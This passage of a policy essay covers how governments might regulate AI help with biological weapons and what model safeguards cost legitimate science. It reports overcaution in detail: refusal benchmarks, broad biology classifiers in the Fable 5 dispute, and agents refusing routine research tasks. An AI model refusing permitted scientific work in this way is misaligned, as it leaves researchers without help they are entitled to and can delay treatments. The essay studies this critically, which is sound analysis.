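In Britain, the Biological Weapons Act 1974 makes it a crime to develop or possess a biological weapon, whatever tools the person used, but no law requires AI developers to check whether their models help people make one. The AI Security Institute tests models, but only with the companies' cooperation. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, which could make such testing compulsory.

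China regulates chatbots before they reach the public. Since August 2023, providers of services that could influence public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules grew out of control over online content and don't set a public threshold for biological ability. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 names the spread of knowledge about biological weapons as a risk, but it is only guidance. China's choices matter to other countries because several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. A Chinese rule that applied before developers published the weights would also protect people in other countries, including those that couldn't enforce a rule of their own.

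The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It defines the weapons by their purpose instead of listing technologies, so it already covers weapons designed with AI. Members must also prohibit such weapons within their own territory. But the treaty places duties on governments and does not set out what model developers must test or block.

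The treaty also has no verification system, so inspectors cannot use its authority to visit a suspicious laboratory. Negotiations to create an inspection system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly ran a biological weapons program called Biopreparat.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed banning the use of AI for biological weapons. For members of the Biological Weapons Convention, such a ban would outlaw little that isn't already illegal. It would be more useful if it obliged governments to regulate the models, for example by requiring tests before release and reports of serious attempts at misuse. It could also be easier to agree than a general treaty on AI, because no government openly defends biological weapons. Compliance would still be hard to verify, especially where scientists run an open-weight model on their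 own computers, because a government that hides a weapons programme would also hide its use of AI.

### Should developers need a licence?

A licensing system would require a regulator's approval before a developer could release, or perhaps train, a sufficiently capable model. The main argument for licensing is that it could prevent the release of a model's weights, which a later fine or lawsuit can't undo. It would also replace the thresholds that companies write and revise for themselves with a threshold set by someone who doesn't profit from the release.

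The main argument against licensing is that the regulator wouldn't know which models to approve, since even the only large laboratory trial couldn't establish how much models help novices. A regulator that required proof of safety could block nearly every strong model, while one that required proof of danger would approve nearly all of them. Licensing might also favour large companies that can afford to apply. Requiring licences only for models that score above a high threshold on biology tests, and in particular for open-weight releases, would reduce these problems and keep most of the benefit.

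### Mandatory outside testing

A testing law would require an independent body to examine a model whether or not the developer wanted it to. Such a law is less drastic than licensing if the developer can release the model whatever the result. It would correct the bias introduced when companies choose their own tests and decide what to publish, and it would give officials evidence for an emergency order.

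The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers who deployed one anyway would face fines of at least $1 million a day, so a violation that lasted a month would cost at least $30 million. California's maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million.

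The strongest objection to requiring tests by law is that too few testers know both virology and language models. If the requirement came before there were enough good testers, companies would pay for superficial reports and point to them as proof of safety. Testers would also need access to models with their safeguards off, which would create another place from which someone could steal the models. A government could begin by requiring tests of the few models that score highest on biology, and cover more models as more testers became available.

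### Liability

Liability would make developers pay for harm that their models helped to cause. New York and Illinois don't let victims sue over violations of their new AI laws, and New York expressly allows a developer to argue that somebody else was responsible. But all three state laws leave duties under other laws intact, so victims could still bring an ordinary negligence claim. They would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injuries. The developer would probably blame the criminal's deliberate act. That defence is weaker if the crime was foreseeable, and developers have published hundreds of pages about this danger.

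Supporters of liability argue that it encourages companies to find the cheapest effective safeguards without waiting for a regulator to specify them. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would help victims by treating AI systems as products under federal liability law.

The first problem with relying on lawsuits is that investigators may be unable to show that the model made a difference. The second is that no company could pay the damages from a pandemic. Business Standard put Anthropic's valuation at more than $900 billion in June 2026. At $8.75 million per life, damages for about 103,000 deaths would use up all of that, so Anthropic's shareholders would lose no more from an epidemic that killed ten million people than from one that killed 103,000. The threat of lawsuits is therefore weakest as a deterrent against the largest epidemics, which dominate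 the forecasts, and it hardly affects a small open-weight developer with few assets.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could deal with part of that problem. If developers had to insure against catastrophic harm, victims would get at least some compensation. Insurers would have a reason to inspect safeguards before anything went wrong, and careful companies would pay lower premiums. The United States already requires operators of nuclear power plants to buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, to contribute to a shared fund.

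Insurers would have difficulty setting the price. In the first round of the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of respondents put the annual chance of a large human-caused outbreak at 0.005 percent or less, and a quarter put it at 1 percent or more. If a policy paid $10 billion after such an outbreak, an insurer would charge about $500,000 a year to cover its expected losses at the lower probability and $100 million at the higher one. Real premiums would be lower because most such outbreaks would not be the insured company's fault, but insurers would also have to estimate what share would be.

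Insurers might have so little information that they refuse to offer cover, or charge careful and careless developers the same premium. A government could set premiums itself using the results of outside tests, but it would need most of the expertise that a licensing system requires.

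## What do these controls cost legitimate science?

Safeguards on language models interrupt thousands of honest users for every attacker they stop, and they most affect scientists who study dangerous diseases. Nobody appears to have measured how much this delays new treatments. But tests show that some models refuse many ordinary biology questions and are no better at recognising danger, so developers could reduce this disruption without giving up safety.

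### The arithmetic of false alarms

Most of a classifier's flags are false alarms, because so few people who ask about biology mean harm. Suppose 1 in a million biology sessions is malicious, and a classifier flags 99 percent of malicious sessions and 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of a million sessions, it will flag about 10,000 harmless ones and, almost certainly, the malicious one.

If *m* is the share of sessions that are malicious, *s* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless sessions it flags, the number of false alarms for each malicious session caught is

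*f* × (1 − *m*) / (*s* × *m*).

Raising *s* from 99 to 100 percent barely changes the answer, but lowering *f* changes it a great deal:

| Harmless sessions flagged | False alarms per malicious session caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 10,000 |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| 0.01% | About 100 |

Whether 10,000 false alarms for each malicious session blocked are too many depends on the cost of a false alarm. If each wastes $10 of somebody's time, together they cost $100,000. At $8.75 million per life, that is worth paying if the classifier prevents at least one death for every 88 or so malicious sessions it blocks. Nobody knows whether real classifiers prevent that many, because most malicious sessions would cause no deaths even if they weren't blocked. Reviewing 10,000 alarms at ten minutes each would also take one employee about a year.

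An average false-alarm rate also doesn't show which users are flagged. If virologists account for 2 percent of sessions, and a classifier flags half of theirs and nobody else's, the overall rate is only 1 percent, even though the virologists could hardly use the model.

### The dispute over Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 had a far higher false-alarm rate than this at its launch in June 2026, because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. Researchers complained at once. Anthropic had promoted the model as a tool for drug discovery (pharmaphorum, *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*), but then sent questions about biological and chemical research to an older model.

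An anonymous biologist made the angriest criticism in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post on Cremieux's blog. The biologist accused Anthropic of making strong public claims about biological danger while showing little public evidence of competence in biology. They argued that such claims could lead governments to impose harsh rules that slow the discovery of new therapies. They also argued that if every future model had Fable 5's original safeguards, people would be unable to ask about their own health or undergraduate coursework.

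The complaint about health and coursework was fair, and Anthropic has since largely dealt with it. The warning about governments is a prediction, and none of the laws described earlier requires developers to block whole subjects.

Anthropic replied in August that building a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. It had therefore made the classifier cover a wide safety margin of questions that were very likely harmless. Programmers were better off because they got the model sooner. Biologists gained much less, since they would have used an older model for their work either way.

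Anthropic reported that biology fallbacks fell 85 percent after the August retuning, but that figure covers all users, and professional biologists may have noticed little change. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 fallbacks had involved professional research, and the new classifier still catches all of those. After an 85 percent cut, 150 fallbacks would remain, including the same 100 that affect professionals.

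Anthropic's help page still advises against using Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1, for professional biology research or drug development, because the classifier blocks so much of virology, toxicology, and drug and molecular design. Anthropic also charges for blocked biology requests, and separately for the weaker model's answer, so scientists can pay for the classifier's mistakes. Anthropic says that false alarms are rarer in biology than in some other restricted areas.

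Vetted access arrived slowly. In September, Anthropic's verification programme for life scientists was still invitation-only, according to IntuitionLabs, a software company. By late November, more than five months after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic was inviting life scientists to apply. Anthropic's own staff did not have to wait. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that a combination of Mythos and Opus models sped up some tasks in early drug development, while the company was blocking life science research in its most capable public model. Outside scientists could not use the same tools or easily check the claim.

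### Why a high refusal rate doesn't mean a safe model

A refusal rate shows how often a model refuses, but not whether it refuses the right requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) separated the two with 141 requests for help with protein design, all describing legitimate research. The requests come in sets of three that ask for the same kind of work on different proteins. One is an ordinary human protein, another comes from a more worrying pathogen, and the third is a toxin or comes from an organism under the strictest controls.

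The researchers put each request to 19 models five times. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent. To measure how well a model distinguishes between requests, they used a statistic called Youden's *J*:

*J* = share of dual-use requests refused − share of harmless requests refused.

A model that refuses everything scores 0, and so does a model that answers everything. A perfect score is 1.

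| Model | All requests refused | Harmless refused | Dual-use refused | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 |

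Kimi K2.6 refused the most requests but barely distinguished harmless from dual-use work. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate but first by *J*. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, refusals of harmless requests more than doubled, while refusals of dual-use requests stayed at 100 percent. Weidener and colleagues call this a step backwards. It was on their test, but the test included no disguised requests, so it can't show whether Opus 4.7 had become harder to trick.

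*J* also has a weakness. It counts every refusal of dual-use research as a success, even when the refusal hinders a scientist developing a treatment for a toxin. The researchers therefore wrote another 15 requests that openly sought to cause harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96 percent of those, and its *J* rises from 0.13 to 0.92 when measured against them. Whether Gemini is badly calibrated or nearly ideal depends on whether the general public should get help with dual-use research, and testing can't answer that question.

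Refusals disrupt longer tasks more, since one refusal can end a whole project. If an AI agent's task has 20 steps and each has an independent 3 percent chance of a refusal, the agent will fail to finish 46 percent of the time.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks whose danger was not obvious from the wording. The systems refused between 7 and 74 percent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 percent of the dangerous ones. Nearly all of them refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the dangerous ones. The two rates were strongly correlated across systems (0.91, where 1 is perfect), so the systems that stopped more dangerous tasks were mostly refusing more of everything.

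Most of these refusals came from the provider's filters, before the model had processed the task. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40 percent of routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4 percent. The comparison is harsher than everyday use, because the routine tasks were full of alarming words and the dangerous ones avoided them. Still, real scientists use those words, and a competent attacker might avoid them. This team and Weidener's team both work for companies that would probably benefit from models that refuse less.

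SecureBio, which has no such commercial interest, found a similar trade-off among the strictest models. Its test has 398 requests that models should refuse and 144 that they should answer. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4 percent of the risky requests, the most of any model, but answered only 76.3 percent of the harmless ones, the fewest. Most models answered more than 98 percent of the harmless requests. Those that the strictest models refused were mainly about subjects close to dangerous ones, not about biology in general.

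Refusing more risky requests doesn't have to make a model much less useful for harmless ones. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 45.5 percent of the risky requests to 73.5 percent, while its results on harmless ones changed by no more than about two points. Refusal rates also depend heavily on the test. Kimi K2.6 refused almost everything in RefusalBench but less than 30 percent of the risky requests in BioTIER, so one refusal score isn't enough to judge a model.

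Companies that build biology tools on top of a hosted model often add their own filter, and it can be hard to tell whether the filter does anything. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) tested six combinations of a hosted model and an added safeguard. ("Uplift" here means a change in test results, not in what a person can do.) To pass, a combination had to interfere with no more than 20 percent of ordinary biology questions, allowing for statistical uncertainty, and interfere more with dual-use requests than with matching harmless ones.

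Two combinations of model and safeguard passed, both using Claude Opus 4.5. But Claude's own refusals already produced a gap of 55.3 percentage points between dual-use and harmless requests. One added safeguard left the gap unchanged, and the other narrowed it by 4.3 points. A customer who saw only the final results would have wrongly credited the safeguards for this gap.

Mahato then tried both combinations on 104 new pairs of requests. One blocked or altered the answers to about 40 percent of the harmless requests and the other about 30 percent, both well over the limit. No added filter could have met the limit, because Claude alone refused about 30 percent, and a later filter can't restore an answer the provider has withheld. The study counts blocked and altered answers, so it doesn't show whether any of these refusals made an attack less likely.

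### Who can get through the vetting?

The obvious remedy is to give vetted scientists access to the blocked abilities. Marshall and colleagues propose that everyone should get answers about general biology, verified researchers should also get help with dual-use work, and only a few specially vetted biosecurity specialists should see the most dangerous material. Most users would then be unaffected, but the rest would face paperwork instead of refusals.

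Paperwork is harder on small laboratories because much of it takes the same time whatever their size. If applications and staff monitoring take 100 hours a year, that is half an hour per scientist at an institute of 200, and 25 hours per scientist in a group of four. A pharmaceutical company with a compliance department can easily meet OpenAI's requirement for a named person to oversee use, but in a small group that person is probably the lead scientist.

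Students and independent researchers depend on someone else's institutional position for access. Anthropic's discounted plan for laboratories, for example, accepts only lead researchers at academic or non-profit institutions, who can then add members of their group. A student whose supervisor doesn't apply can't join, and neither can a scientist between jobs. The plan also leaves the access problem unsolved for biologists and chemists, who Anthropic said at the announcement would still be limited to Opus models.

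Some exceptions are more generous. Anthropic said that projects in its grant programme for rare-disease research might be eligible for exemptions if they were likely to trigger its biology classifiers. One existing user is a small non-profit that studies genetic disorders affecting fewer than 1 in 50,000 births. Project-specific exemptions suit groups like this, which may have a good reason for access but no large institution behind them.

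Researchers in poorer countries face the highest barriers, and excluding them can harm everyone. Scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021 and warned the rest of the world. A vetting system that recognises only well-known American and European institutions would shut out many people who could give the next warning. Regional health agencies could vouch for laboratories they already work with, though a developer would have to trust the agency's checks.

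### What earlier controls cost

After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US Congress required laboratories to register if they held certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, called select agents. The FBI checks the people who work with these agents, and the law bars some groups from working with them, including many citizens of countries that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism.

Many scientists feared that the rules would drive people out of the field. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) checked this against published research on anthrax and Ebola, using a common bacterium that the rules didn't cover as a comparison. After 2002, the numbers of papers and researchers rose, and institutions collaborated more. But researchers left the field faster than in the comparison group, and each paper cost roughly two to five times as much research money as before.

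The rules probably explain only part of that increase. Congress also greatly increased biodefence funding after 2001, and much of the money went on new buildings and on newcomers who took years to produce results. The study is therefore good evidence that a field can grow under strict controls if governments pay enough, but weak evidence of how much the controls themselves cost. AI companies that restrict their models' help with biology have so far offered much less compensation. Anthropic, for example, offers research credits of up to $50,000 per project.

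Fear of the rules can also do damage that doesn't show up in counts of papers. In October 2001, before the main rules existed, Iowa State University destroyed its old anthrax collection because of security concerns. Some scientists later argued that the samples could have helped investigators trace that year's anthrax letters.

Withholding information has been harder than vetting people. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States studied how H5N1 bird flu might become able to spread between mammals. That December, a US government advisory board recommended that the journals leave out details that could help others repeat the work. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised papers and new information, and both studies had been published in full by June.

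One reason for the reversal was that nobody had a practical way to give the missing details only to the scientists and health officials who needed them. The controls still delayed useful work, even though no details were withheld in the end. Flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in related experiments in January 2012, and it lasted a year. The Dutch government also made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he could publish.

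AI companies should set up vetted access before they block a subject, not months afterwards. The dispute also started too late, after the experiments were over and other scientists had heard about the results.

### Restricting biological data

Some biosecurity researchers want to control the data that future AI models learn from, and RAND's strategy includes vetting those who seek access to the riskiest data. In early 2026, researchers from Johns Hopkins and other universities proposed sorting data into Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most biological data would stay open, and the strictest controls would apply to new data that link changes in a dangerous virus to changes in what it can do.

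The case for restricting access to data is that a small amount of it may account for much of the danger. Scientists already accept similar limits to protect patients' privacy, and have to apply for access to much human genetic data. But nobody can recall data, or model weights, once people have downloaded them, so controls would work best on data that scientists haven't yet produced.

The case against restricting access to data is strongest during an outbreak. Chinese scientists released the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and its government partners settled on a vaccine design two days later. A two-week application process would have taken seven times as long as the design. Genomes from a current outbreak should therefore stay open or be available immediately, even if experimental results about the same virus are restricted.

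GISAID, a database used by influenza researchers, is a compromise between open and restricted access. Users must identify themselves and agree to terms that protect the people who contributed the data. Scientists in many countries share data there that they might not put in a fully open database. Indonesia, for example, stopped sharing bird flu samples around 2007 because it feared that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines Indonesians couldn't afford. But some scientists have complained that they lost access to GISAID without a clear explanation, so any controlled database needs published rules and a quick appeals process.

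### When delay costs lives

A control that delays a medicine can kill people, as an attack can, though nobody will know who they were. If a treatment would save *L* lives a year, delaying it by *t* years causes about *L* × *t* deaths. For a treatment that would save 10,000 lives a year, a two-week delay causes about 380 deaths.

That is close to the 400 expected deaths that a perfect control on hosted models averted in the earlier example, where hosted models had a four-month lead over open models. But that example used the smallest epidemic in the forecasting survey, with 100,000 deaths. With Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths, the same control would avert 10,000 expected deaths, and the treatment would have to arrive a year late to cancel the benefit. So the comparison depends mostly on how many deaths one expects from an epidemic and how much delay one attributes to the control.

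Delays could do the most harm when they affect vaccine work during a pandemic. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year, an average of 1.2 million a month. A safeguard that delayed vaccine designers by even a few days during a pandemic could do more harm than it prevented in many ordinary years. Model developers could prepare by approving vaccine laboratories in advance and promising them an immediate human decision if a classifier blocks their work in an emergency.

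Outside emergencies, these controls probably delay science much less than critics suggest. A scientist who is blocked from using Fable 5 can still use Opus 5 and other companies' models, and so loses only the help that Fable 5 would have added. New drugs also spend years in clinical trials, which a better model does little to shorten. Anthropic acknowledges that many obstacles to faster drug development are more about policy and operations than scientific ability.

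Critics and developers both tend to judge benefits and risks by different standards. Someone who doubts that a model can help an attacker in the lab should also doubt that it will soon transform laboratory medicine. A company that advertises faster drug discovery can't dismiss the harm of blocking it. The standards needn't be identical, because a trained scientist can use a model's advice better than a novice can.

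A trial could directly measure how much these controls slow legitimate research. Anthropic could randomly choose which of its verified applicants get Mythos first, then compare their progress over several months with that of applicants still using Opus. Since the company can't admit everyone at once, few applicants would wait longer than they would without the trial.
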